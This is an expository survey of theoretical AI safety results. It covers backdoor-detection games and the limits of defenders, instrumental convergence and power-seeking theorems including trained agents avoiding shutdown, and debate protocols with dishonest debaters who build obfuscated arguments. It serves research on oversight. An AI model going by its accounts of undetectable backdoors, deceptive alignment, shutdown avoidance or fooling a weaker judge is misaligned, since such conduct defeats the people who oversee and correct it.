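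In the proper order, the attacker has to choose a marked input before the trigger is drawn. The trigger is then almost certainly some other input, on which $f$ outputs 0, so $f^*$ has to output 1 there. The defender can reject whenever the function outputs 1 on the given input. With 20-bit inputs, this strategy loses about one game in a million. Moving the choice of $f$ ahead of the draw therefore raises the defender's chance of winning from one half to nearly one, even though the functions are the same and the trigger is still random.

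### How large a backdoor can an unlimited defender catch?

For other classes the answer depends on how flexible the functions are. A class *shatters* a set of inputs if every way of labelling them with 0s and 1s matches some function in the class. The *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Indicator functions have VC dimension 1, because they can give any single input either label but none of them outputs 1 on two inputs. For neural networks the VC dimension is roughly comparable to the number of parameters.

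Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing time can win with probability approaching 1 exactly when $\varepsilon$ becomes small compared with $1/d$, where $d$ is the VC dimension. They show that some strategy wins with probability at least $1-15d\varepsilon$, and that none can guarantee more than $1-\tfrac12(d-1)\varepsilon$ unless this bound falls below one half, which guessing always achieves.

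When $d=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.00001$, the backdoor changes at most one input in 100,000. The defender can then win at least 98.5% of games, and no strategy can guarantee more than 99.95%. If the backdoor may change one input in 100, the upper limit falls to 50.5%.

The winning strategy is to relearn the function from samples and check whether the relearned version agrees with the given one on the suspicious input. It uses a prediction method by David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth, which takes $m-1$ labelled samples and predicts the label of a new random input with an error rate of at most $d/m$. More samples make the prediction more accurate, but they also make it more likely that one of them is an input the attacker altered.

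In the numerical case, the defender draws 20,000 samples for each prediction. The chance that they include an altered input is at most 20%. If they include none, the samples are exactly what the original function would have produced, and the method predicts that function's label with an average error of at most 0.5%. The defender repeats this 2,000 times with fresh samples and rejects if most of the predictions differ from the function's actual output.

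The vote goes wrong on a backdoored function only if altered samples alone, or ordinary prediction errors alone, spoil at least a quarter of the predictions. Altered samples spoil at most 20% on average, and because the repetitions are independent, the chance that they reach 25% is below one in 20,000. Prediction errors are not independent, since an awkward input can cause errors in every repetition. But because their average rate is 0.5%, they can reach 25% on at most 2% of triggers. For a clean function the bound is 1%, because errors would have to spoil half the vote. The average of the two bounds is about 1.5%.

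The proof of the 2% figure relies on the trigger being random. The prediction method is accurate on average over inputs, but an attacker who could choose the trigger would choose one where the method fails.

Shattering sets the upper limit on confidence. Every labelling of a shattered set belongs to the class, so if the attacker changes the label of one input, the result is as ordinary a member of the class as the original, and the defender can only guess whether a label was changed. The attacker can give each of $d-1$ such inputs probability $\varepsilon$, so the trigger is one of them with probability $(d-1)\varepsilon$, and the defender loses half of those games.

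Besides relearning, Christiano and colleagues analyse a defence in which the defender draws one random function from those close to the given one, with closer functions more likely, and rejects the input if the two functions disagree on it. The guarantee is weaker than relearning's by a logarithmic factor, but they consider this defence more promising for real backdoors because it takes a single draw and a practical version could start from the given model's parameters.

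### A defender with limited time

The prediction method above takes exponential time. If we require the defender to run in polynomial time, the quantifiers stay in the same order, but "there exists $A$" ranges over a smaller set.

A class is *efficiently defendable* if there is a polynomial $p$ such that, for every $\delta$ and every $\varepsilon$ below $1/p(n, 1/\delta)$, a polynomial-time strategy wins with confidence $1-\delta$. If the definition required this for every $\varepsilon$, almost no class would satisfy it, even if the strategy had unlimited time, because of the upper limit above.

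A class is *efficiently PAC learnable* ("probably approximately correct") if a single polynomial-time algorithm can learn any function in the class from random labelled examples, whatever their distribution. With high probability, the algorithm must output a hypothesis that is wrong on only a small fraction of inputs. Every such class is efficiently defendable, because the defender can replace the slow prediction method with the learning algorithm and then vote as before.

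The converse fails, at least in a model of computation where programs can consult a shared random function. There, Christiano and colleagues consider a class of $2^n$ functions that behave like independent random ones. No efficient algorithm can learn them. But any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no legal $f^*$, and the defender can accept everything. This is a rather cheap way to win. A modified class does give the attacker legal moves, and the defender still wins by reading the function's description. The authors conjecture that a class of ordinary, efficiently computable functions also separates defence from learning, if one-way functions exist. (A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert.)

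*Decision trees* are a more natural case. A decision tree reads one input bit at a time and branches on its value until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. When inputs are uniformly random, a defender can detect triggers by checking how deep the leaf reached by the input is, which takes only as long as evaluating the tree once.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, the defender may lose 1% of games, and $\varepsilon$ is below one in ten billion. The defender rejects if the input's path to its leaf checks 17 or more different bits. A leaf that deep covers less than one input in 100,000, so all the deep leaves of a clean tree together cover less than 1% of inputs. The original and the backdoored tree disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves as the trigger. If both leaves were shallow, more than one input in ten billion would reach them, and the trees would disagree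 more often than $\varepsilon$ allows. Since the original's leaf is almost certainly shallow, the backdoored tree's leaf must be deep.

Christiano and colleagues call this defence *mechanistic* because it examines how the function computes its answer, without sampling other inputs. They know of few other mechanistic defences. In Boolean formulas, looking for gates that receive an unusual pattern of inputs would not detect every backdoor. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula in which every gate receives every pattern at least one time in eight on random inputs to the formula.

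If one-way functions and *indistinguishability obfuscation* exist, the class of polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites circuits so that no efficient algorithm can tell apart the rewritten versions of two circuits with the same behaviour. The result holds even when the backdoor changes the circuit's output on only one of the $2^n$ inputs, and a polynomial-time defender then does only negligibly better than a coin flip.

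A defender with unlimited computation would win the same game almost every time. Circuits with descriptions of a million bits have VC dimension at most a million, since shattering $d$ inputs takes $2^d$ different functions. If inputs are 100 bits long, a backdoor on a single input has $\varepsilon = 2^{-100}$, and a defender using the voting strategy loses less than once in $10^{22}$ games. The circuit contains enough information to detect the backdoor, but no efficient algorithm can extract it.

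Christiano and colleagues single out an open question, whether circuits of logarithmic depth, a class between trees and general circuits, are efficiently defendable. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant proved that this class is not efficiently learnable under a cryptographic assumption, as *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) reviews. An efficient defence would therefore have to work without relearning the function.

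### Letting the attacker choose the input

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) reverses two of the roles. Nature chooses the distribution, including the correct labels, and the attacker chooses the input as well as the model. The defender only has to produce a *canonical* answer, one that is accurate on average and doesn't depend on what the attacker did. The symmetry argument does not apply, because the defender no longer has to work out what some original model would have output.

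For models that output real numbers, the security condition has roughly this form, where $A$ is now a procedure that repairs the model's answers and $f$ ranges over models that are accurate on most inputs:

$$\exists A\ \ \forall \mathcal D\ \ \exists g\ \ \forall f\ \ \forall x^*:\quad |A^f(x^*) - g(x^*)|\le\delta \ \text{ with high probability.}$$

The canonical function $g$ has to be fixed before the attacker chooses the model $f$. Otherwise $g$ could be $f$ itself, and a procedure that returned the model's own answers, including the backdoored ones, would satisfy the condition.

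The distributions $\mathcal D$ range over a restricted family, for instance those whose labels are close to a linear function of the input. In the linear case, the defender picks two random points on a line through the attacker's input, queries the model at both, and extrapolates. Each point on its own is uniformly distributed, so the model is probably accurate there, wherever the attacker hid the bad answers. The defender repeats this and takes the median to remove the occasional bad value. The defender thus supplies the randomness that Christiano and colleagues had to assume. With 100 input variables, however, the model must be within 0.0005 of the linear function on most inputs to guarantee an answer within 1 of the canonical value. The defender must also know that the truth is nearly linear, or has some similar structure, which is hard to imagine for the behaviour of a language model.

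*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) instead restricts the attacker, who can influence a model only through the labels of its training data. A training procedure that installs a backdoor this way has learned, from labelled examples, the rule that determines which inputs are triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. Training therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for any efficient defender to learn.

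Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two trigger rules that each depended on a secret. The attack and the defender's reconstruction became more successful together when the rule was learnable, and both stayed at chance when it was hard to learn. This is consistent with the negative result for circuits, where the attacker writes the function directly. Kaneko's setup also gives the defender much more help than the game of Christiano and colleagues, because the defender receives a representative set of known triggers. In their game, the defender sees one input and has to decide whether it is a trigger.

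| Who chooses what, in order | Limit on the defender | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker picks $f$, then the defender picks a strategy | None | The defender always wins. |
| Attacker picks $f$ and $f^*$, then chance draws the trigger | None | Accepting everything wins with probability at least $1-\varepsilon/2$. |
| Attacker picks $f$, chance draws the trigger, attacker picks $f^*$ | None | Confidence approaches 1 exactly when $\varepsilon$ is small compared with 1/VC. |
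| The same | Polynomial time | Possible for every efficiently learnable class and for some others. Impossible for polynomial-size circuits, under cryptographic assumptions. Open for logarithmic depth. |
| Chance draws the trigger, then attacker picks $f$ and $f^*$ | None | A coin flip for indicator functions, which have VC dimension 1. |
| Attacker picks the trigger and both functions | None | A coin flip for the same class, since the attacker can pick the trigger at random. |
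| Nature picks the distribution, then attacker picks the model and the input | Polynomial time | A canonical answer is possible if the true labels are nearly linear, or have certain other simple structures. |
| Attacker picks a trigger rule and acts only through training labels | Polynomial time | The defender can reconstruct any rule that training installs, given enough labelled triggers. |

### What a random trigger leaves out

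The theorem about VC dimension looks encouraging for detecting deceptive alignment. If a deceptive model differed from a well-behaved one on more than about 1/VC of the training inputs, training would probably correct the difference. So any deception that survives should be rare enough for a defender with unlimited computing power to catch.

The theorem is true, but ARC doesn't believe that the argument carries over to deceptive alignment. The voting strategy works because the trigger is placed at random, so fresh samples are unlikely to include it. A deceptive model would misbehave when its own reasoning concluded that it was safe to do so, which isn't random. Training a replacement model would also repeat the process that produced the deception. Other methods that favour "normal" functions have a similar weakness, since part of the worry is that training might favour deceptive alignment.

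ARC suggests other ways to break the symmetry between the original and the backdoored function. The game could require the original to be learned from a dataset, or let the attacker choose any trigger that meets a condition that takes a lot of computation to check. It could also limit the attacker's computing time, or give the defender a record of the attacker's computation, which would be analogous to watching a model being trained.

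The last of these would defeat the attack behind the negative result for circuits. That attack relies on a secret key that the attacker used to build the function, and a defender who had the key could easily tell the two functions apart. By 2026 the Alignment Research Center had made this approach central to its plans. Winer writes that if someone could adversarially obfuscate a model's weights, analysing the finished model would be hopeless in the worst case, so the Center intends to record structure as training adds it.

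## Worst case, average case and "most": whether most goals favour seeking power

In the backdoor game, the defender must handle every function the attacker might choose, but only typical triggers, because triggers are drawn at random. Other claims about AI systems can also be about every member of a class or about a typical one, and people often don't say which they mean.

A *worst-case* claim covers every object in a class, including one that an adversary picked. An *average-case* claim gives the average of some quantity over a stated probability distribution. A *high-probability* claim is that the quantity stays within a limit on all but a small share of draws from that distribution. Many people call both of the last two "average-case", but one can hold when the other fails. If a system does no damage in 99 deployments out of 100 and a billion dollars of damage in the other, it is harmless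 with probability 99%, but its average damage is ten million dollars per deployment.

A worst-case claim is what you need against an adversary, and it doesn't depend on where the object came from. But a single exception refutes it, and even a true worst-case claim may be infeasible to prove. For example, some circuits that always output 1 may have no short proof that they do. An average-case claim tolerates exceptions, but the distribution it assumes has to roughly match reality. If nothing is more than ten times as likely in reality as under the assumed distribution, a 1% failure rate under that distribution means at most 10% in practice. No such bound is available for trained neural networks, because training finds networks that a random choice of weights would almost never produce.

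"Most" also depends on a distribution, though less obviously. For an infinite set, it means nothing until someone chooses a *measure*, a rule that gives each subset a size. For example, most squares with sides up to one metre have sides under 60 centimetres if every length is equally likely (60%), but not if every area is equally likely (36%).

### One final state or three

Many researchers think that most goals give an agent a reason to stay in operation, keep its options open and gain power. Nick Bostrom called this *instrumental convergence*, meaning that different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) expects systems that plan strategically in pursuit of problematic objectives to have such incentives by default.

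The worst-case version, that every goal favours seeking power, is false, since an agent that only wants to be switched off has no reason to survive. Gallow (2024) proves in *Instrumental Divergence* that whenever two acts differ in their expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour the first and infinitely many favour the second. So the claim has to be about "most" goals, and defining "most" requires a measure over goals.

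Take an agent that can go left or right. Left leads to a final state $a$. Right leads to a further choice between final states $b$, $c$ and $d$. Only the reward of the final state counts, and the four rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, so there are no ties. Going right is then optimal with probability 3/4.

To see why, take any four different numbers as the rewards. They can be assigned to the states in 24 ways. In six of these $a$ gets the largest number, and in the other 18 $b$, $c$ or $d$ does. Equivalently, whenever left is best, swapping the reward of $a$ with that of $b$, $c$ or $d$ gives three different goals for which right is best. The argument works for any distribution without ties that stays the same when the states exchange rewards, even if the rewards aren't independent.

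Now let the reward of $a$ be the best of nine draws from that distribution, while $b$, $c$ and $d$ get one draw each. The largest of the 12 draws is equally likely to be any of them, and nine belong to $a$, so left is optimal with probability 3/4. If the draws are uniform between 0 and 1, the same goals are possible as before and only their probabilities have changed, yet the answer has reversed. Such a skew towards $a$ could arise in practice. If $a$ is "shut down when asked", developers will try to train agents that value it.

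The list of final states also affects the measure. Suppose the agent on the left can choose among four orders in which to power down its parts, and goals can distinguish between these orders. Left then has four final states against three, so it is optimal with probability 4/7 if rewards are independent and identically distributed.

### Optimal policies

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) contains the first general theorems. The environment has finitely many states, with fixed probabilities of moving between them, and each state has a reward. The "agent" is an optimal policy, which gets the most reward possible. A reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is the discount rate.

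They define the power of a state $s$ as the reward an optimal agent could collect from there, averaged over a distribution of reward functions $R$:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb E_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

Here $V^*_R$ is the largest achievable discounted reward. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over where it already is, and the fraction keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, POWER is 1/2 at $a$ and 3/4 at the point where the agent can choose between $b$, $c$ and $d$, since the best of three draws averages 3/4.

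POWER depends on the distribution over reward functions, and a distribution that rewards only shutdown gives the shutdown state the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore define "most" by counting a distribution's relabellings, which assign the same rewards to different states. An inequality holds for "most" distributions if, for every starting distribution, at least as many relabellings strictly satisfy it as violate it. The definition combines a worst-case claim about the starting distribution with a count of its relabellings.

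The main results compare two actions. Suppose the options after one contain a relabelled copy of the options after the other, and no third action leads to the same states. Then, for every discount rate, the action that leads to more options is at least as likely to be optimal under most distributions. For agents that maximise average reward over unlimited time, only the states where they end up matter, and they tend to avoid any particular final state, including shutdown, if they could end up in several others.

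The theorem implies little about any one agent, as the best-of-nine distribution shows. This distribution has four relabellings, depending on which state gets the nine draws. When $a$ gets them, left is optimal with probability 3/4. When $b$, $c$ or $d$ gets them, right is optimal with probability 11/12. Three of the four relabellings favour right, so the theorem holds, but the one that favours left may be the one that describes the agent. The three-to-one majority can be treated as a probability only if all the relabellings are considered equally likely. Turner and colleagues make this point in a footnote, and acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

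They also show that an action that leads to more POWER can be less likely to be optimal. In one small environment with uniform rewards, one action leads to POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the first is optimal only a third of the time, because it is a detour for most reward functions. So "optimal policies tend to seek power" is neither true by definition nor true in every environment.

### Retargetable decision-makers and trained agents

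Real systems are rarely optimal, so Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replace the optimal policy with any procedure that has an adjustable parameter, such as a utility function. The procedure is *retargetable* from a set of outcomes $A$ to a set $B$, with multiplicity $n$, if every parameter setting that favours $A$ has $n$ rearrangements that favour $B$. The rearrangements must be permitted settings, and different swaps must never produce the same setting. Counting then shows that at least $n$ times as many rearrangements favour $B$ as favour $A$. In the four-state problem, $n$ is 3.

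The theorem covers agents that settle for any outcome above a threshold, and even agents that minimise their utility. In the four-state problem, a minimiser also goes right with probability 3/4, because the worst state is usually among the three on the right. The theorem does not cover an agent that always goes left regardless of its parameter. $B$ counts as the powerful option when only an agent that stays alive can reach its outcomes; the theorem itself contains no measure of power.

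An example from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* again shows how much the measure matters. The player starts with five possible actions. Suppose all except "down" are fatal. If goals assign rewards to final outcomes, most of them favour going down and staying alive, because a living player can reach far more outcomes. If goals assign rewards to the first action itself, four out of five favour a fatal one. Turner and Tadepalli consider the second kind of goal less worrying and less useful in practice. This seems right, but it is a judgement about which goals real systems have.

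They speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never leaves the game's first room, so no choice of reward can make it pursue anything outside. An algorithm that explores the whole level can be trained to pursue anything there by changing the reward.

Training also selects among goals, so an agent's final goal isn't random. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, therefore consider only the goals under which everything the agent did in training was optimal. In the game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the end of the level during training, these include "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level".

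They then put the agent in a new state, where one action shuts it down. Let $n$ be the number of reachable states that the agent could revisit often enough for its discounted visits to each to add up to more than one. By the theorem, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. For $n = 99$, this bound is 99%.

The proof swaps rewards again. The agent receives the shutdown state's reward once, but it can receive the reward of a revisitable state repeatedly. If shutdown is optimal, its reward must therefore be larger than that of every revisitable state. Swapping the shutdown reward with any one of theirs makes survival the better choice, which gives $n$ possible swaps. Each swap leaves the agent's training behaviour optimal, because it changes the rewards only of states the agent never visited in training.

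The result depends heavily on some of its assumptions. Rewards can't be negative. If all rewards were negative, $\gamma$ were close to 1 and every alternative to shutdown went on for ever, almost every goal would favour shutdown, because it incurs one penalty instead of an endless series. The agent must also be unable to reach any training state from the new one. Finally, Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent has learned a goal, drawn uniformly from the compatible set. Their own example makes this last assumption doubtful. When experimenters moved the coin, the CoinRun agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It had carried over a simple rule from training, whereas a uniform draw would have given the unfamiliar states rewards unrelated to anything it had learned.

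### Taking away the later choice

Suppose going right now leads to a lottery in which $b$, $c$ and $d$ are equally likely, instead of a choice among them. With uniform rewards, each action is then better half the time, so all of the bias towards going right came from being able to choose later.

Gallow proves this for one-off decisions in general. His agent, Sia, is a superintelligence that maximises expected utility and has randomly sampled desires. The desirability of each possible world is independent of the others and symmetrically distributed around a common average. Under these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. The result can fail without symmetry. If rewards follow an exponential distribution, in which a few are very large, the lottery over $b$, $c$ and $d$ beats $a$ 58% of the time.

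Gallow counts an act as convergent if Sia has a better than $1/n$ chance of choosing it from $n$ acts, which is a much weaker standard than being likely to choose it. He finds three biases:

- Sia favours acts that leave less to chance, if desirabilities follow a normal distribution. The value of a gamble is an average over several worlds, so it is less often extreme, and less often the best of three or more acts.
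- Sia favours acts that allow more choices later. If a different prize is on offer each day and taking one ends the game, Sia will probably not take the first. With four prizes this is the four-state problem, and the probability of waiting is 3/4 if their values are identically distributed.
- Sia often favours keeping its desires. Suppose that changing them would make Sia pick prize $a$, while keeping them leaves a choice between $a$ and $b$, and Sia may also care whether its desires change. There are then three possible results, two of which involve keeping the desires, so with identically distributed values the probability of keeping them is 2/3.

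Whether rationality requires the third bias is a separate question. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

So Gallow and Turner agree about the mathematics of later choices but disagree about whether having more choices means having more power. In Gallow's counterexample, Sia can either stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which leads to the same choice again if Sia survives. Playing opens up many more plans, so Sia will probably play. A bias towards having more choices is therefore not a bias towards survival. Gallow concludes that the convergence thesis contains "grains of truth" but is "mostly false".

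The counterexample relies on what Gallow calls a grand world, where Sia can care about every detail, including how and when it dies. He argues that an agent in the real world faces decisions of this kind. That is a fair point about which goals are possible, but treating them all as equally likely is again a choice of measure, and it makes Sia as likely to prefer dying in the third round as living.

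### Power as a set of lotteries

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the thesis. Its agent also maximises expected utility, but in a finite decision tree. The agent's utility function is drawn from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike and rules out almost nothing, and utilities need not be independent or symmetric around their average. A goal is convergent only if the agent tends to pursue it under *every* such distribution, so this is another worst-case claim about distributions.

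In Tarsney's account an agent's power is the set of lotteries over outcomes that it can bring about, and there are four ways for one set to be larger than another:

| The larger set contains | Probability that a random agent chooses it over the smaller |
|---|---|
| the smaller set and more | above 1/2 |
| the smaller set, entirely in its interior | 1 |
| a relabelled copy of the smaller set and more | at least 1/2 |
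| a relabelled copy of the smaller set, entirely in its interior | above 1/2 |

Only the third relation holds in the four-state problem, so the theorem guarantees less than the actual 3/4. None of the four relations ranks the options in the Russian roulette game, because staying safe makes an outcome certain and no plan that begins with a shot does.

Gallow warns that some definitions make it trivial that power is useful. If power means being able to pursue one's ends with no downside, more of it never hurts, but the same is true of being able to dance the Macarena with no downside. Tarsney replies that his first two relations don't mention the agent's ends, and that the second has a consequence for behaviour, since an agent will accept some small risk of a bad outcome to get the larger set. He also argues that survival is an instance of the first relation, since a living agent can do nothing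 and get the same results as a dead one. This argument needs an idealisation that Gallow would reject, because being dead and being idle are different outcomes in a grand world.

Tarsney also proves that no ranking of all decision trees by power can be convergent. Suppose there are four outcomes and two options. The first option lets the agent eliminate one outcome of its choice and face equal chances of the other three. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that likes everything except one outcome gets expected utility 1 from the first option and 5/6 from the second. An agent that likes only one outcome gets 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. Both types of agent can come from distributions that treat all outcomes alike, so predicting which kind of power agents want requires knowing whether they tend to like most outcomes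 or only a few.

He thinks the thesis is most predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would be useful for nearly every goal. The thesis may predict little in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options.

| Work | "Agent" | "Power" | "Most" | What it implies |
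|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | An optimal policy in a known, finite environment | Average achievable reward | At least as many relabellings of any distribution for as against | None of the others |
| Turner and Tadepalli | Any retargetable procedure | Access to a larger set of outcomes, informally | At least $n$ times as many rearrangements for as against | Turner and colleagues' results on optimal choice, but not those on POWER |
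| Krakovna and Kramar | A trained agent with a goal that fits its training | Avoiding shutdown | At least $n/(n+1)$ of compatible goals | None of the others; it is an application of Turner and Tadepalli's theorem |
| Gallow | An expected-utility maximiser with independent, symmetric desires | No single definition; he tests survival, resources and later choices separately | Better than a $1/n$ chance among $n$ acts | None of the others, and it contradicts none of their theorems |
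| Tarsney | An expected-utility maximiser in a finite decision tree | A larger set of available lotteries | A probability bound under every distribution that treats outcomes alike | None of the others, though it uses the same permutation argument |

### From useful to pursued

Bostrom infers that most agents will pursue power because it would help with most goals. Gallow objects that being a billionaire would help him with many things, but he isn't going to spend his life trying to become one. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's thesis also needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal.

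The four-state problem shows the effect of costs. Let rewards be uniform between 0 and 1, and let going right cost $c$. Right is then optimal with probability

$$\tfrac34 - c + \tfrac{c^4}{4},$$

which is 45% for $c = 0.3$. Costs matter less when power brings many options. With 1,000 final states on the right instead of three, the same cost leaves right optimal 70% of the time. So objections about cost carry most weight against modest gains in power, which fits Tarsney's view that near-absolute power is the case to worry about.

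In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) adds a third claim, that many agents will pursue power to a degree that would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. He argues that the case for existential risk needs this claim and that the theorems don't establish it. People want money, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which seek power without destroying every competitor.

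Power for one agent also doesn't always mean less for another. In Tarsney's example, each friend in a group ordering a pizza has absolute power over the toppings, because the friends always defer to each other. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet understand formally when agents that seek POWER disempower others.

The remaining question is whether real goals resemble a random draw. Thorstad thinks they don't, at least for language models. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and it refused to give everyone tumours for the sake of research. This shows that the model can identify the problem, but an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what an agent would do with real opportunities. Tarsney takes no position, and says he has not argued that the goals of actual AI agents will be close to random.

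## Efficiency requirements: judging a debate between stronger AI systems

Whether most goals favour power depends on a measure over goals, but nobody has to compute anything for the claim to be true. Someone does have to run a method for overseeing AI systems, so a statement about such a method can be true but useless if it ignores how much computation the method needs. In chess, for example, either White can force a win, or Black can, or both can force at least a draw. A program that examined every possible game would find out which, and it would be easy to write, but no computer could finish running it. Similarly, in the backdoor game, a defender with unlimited computation can detect backdoors that an efficient one can't.

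An efficiency requirement that involves several parties has to specify whose computing time is limited. In a *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge weaker than either of them picks the winner. The intuition is that the judge can get the right answer this way even when the question is far too hard for the judge to answer alone. The claim is interesting because the judge's computing time is limited. Limiting the honest debater's time makes the claim harder to prove but more useful, because a real system has to play that part. Limiting the dishonest debater's time makes the claim easier to prove, but the guarantee then fails against a dishonest debater that exceeds the limit.

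### Debaters with unlimited time

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems by having them debate each other in front of a human. They based the proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and considered it an empirical question whether the claim holds in any particular setting. In support, they proved a theorem in which a polynomial-time algorithm replaces the human judge.

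The theorem concerns *PSPACE*, the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can decide using memory polynomial in the input size, with no limit on time. One example is whether the first player can force a win in Go when the number of turns is limited. For every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge such that the debater arguing for the correct answer wins a debate of polynomial length if both debaters play optimally.

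The proof matches quantifiers to moves in a game. Every PSPACE question is equivalent to one of the form "there is a first statement such that for every reply there is a further statement, and so on, such that a quick final check succeeds". The debaters choose the statements in turn, and the judge runs the check. A single statement gives the class NP, and a statement followed by a reply gives $\Sigma_2^p$, the class of the question about trigger patches in image classifiers.

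Suppose two debaters are asked how many primes are below $2^{300}$. The first debater states a total and a count for the lower half of the range, which also fixes the count for the upper half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and the second debater points to that half. The first debater then splits that half the same way. After 300 rounds one number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. In the whole debate, the judge has done some additions and subtractions and one primality test.

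The honest debater has a much harder task, because it has to know which half contains the error. The fastest exact counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would take about $2^{150}$ (roughly $10^{45}$) steps. So the theorem makes the judge efficient by giving the honest debater an impossible amount of work. Irving and colleagues called the complexity results analogies only, and did not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

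If the debaters have unlimited computing power, the judge needs even less time than the 2018 theorem allows. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of the input and the debate the judge has to read. For a circuit with $s$ gates, $\log_2 s + 3$ bits are enough. One debater writes down the value of every gate, the other points to a gate whose value is wrong, and the judge reads the pointer, that gate's value and the values of its two inputs. For a million gates, this comes to 23 bits. In general, a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to $\log n$, where $n$ is the input's length, can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a helper string that depends only on $n$. This is encouraging because human time is scarce, but it doesn't reduce the honest debater's work.

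### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debate with human debaters and judges on physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument whose fatal error was very hard to locate. They call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

Suppose a dishonest debater defends a false claim by splitting it into 1,000 subclaims that together imply it. Exactly one subclaim is false, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater may be certain that the original claim is false, but it can win only by pointing to the false subclaim, and a random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. If it guesses wrong, the judge examines a true subclaim and sides with the dishonest debater.

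Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for such arguments in formal logic. To defend a false claim $F$, the debater picks a statement $A$ that seems about as likely to be true as false, and argues for both "$A$" and "if $A$, then $F$". Exactly one of these is false, the first if $A$ is false and the second if $A$ is true. The debater then splits each of the two statements again in a similar way. After ten levels there are 1,024 subclaims, exactly one of them false, and finding it requires knowing which of the statements picked along the way are true.

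The judge can't reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones can be just as long. If an honest debater offers 1,000 true subclaims, its opponent can insist that one is false without saying which. To the judge, this looks much the same as the dishonest case, and a spot check will almost always find a true subclaim in either. The judge would have to check 900 subclaims to have a 90% chance of finding a single flaw, which would leave little need for a debate.

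None of this contradicts the 2018 theorem, because an unlimited honest debater would know which subclaim is false. But Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the honest debater is limited, we can essentially trust only conclusions that it has the computing resources to verify. In the complexity analogy, the class of questions that debate can settle shrinks from PSPACE to *MA*, which is like NP except that the verifier may use randomness and occasionally make mistakes. They believe this excludes many important decisions. For example, long experience can justify an expert's 90% confidence in an answer even if the expert can't write an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step.

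### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) includes a limit on the honest debater's running time in its definition. A debate is *doubly efficient* if the honest debater runs in polynomial time and the judge does much less work than the debater. The honest side must win, or at least win more often than not, even against an opponent with unlimited time.

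Their model also includes human judgement, as a black box that the computation may consult at any step. Complexity theorists already knew how a weak verifier can check the work of a single powerful prover, but their main theorems fail in general when the computation includes such a black box. Making two provers compete solves this problem. (More recently, *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) has extended doubly-efficient proofs with only one prover to computations that use a black box.)

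In the simplest protocol, the first debater writes out every step of the computation. The second points to a step it believes is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the first debater lied, an honest opponent can find the error by redoing the computation, which takes polynomial time. If the first debater told the truth, every step is correct, so the opponent can't find a false one even with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the computation is.

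Real human judgement is less consistent, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider the case where the black box's answers vary at random. Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The first debater leaves out a study and predicts that three quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in it. If the second debater objects, human raters look at the study, and the first debater wins when the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

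Small errors in such predictions could add up over a long computation. The theorem therefore assumes that changing every judgement's probability by at most $x$ changes the probability of the final answer by at most $Kx$. The number of judgements needed grows with $K^2$ but is "constant" in the sense that it no longer depends on the length of the computation. Even for $K = 1$, however, the protocol as published requires about 20 million samples of human judgement to settle one objection. Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked a version of this theorem in Lean, with different constants.

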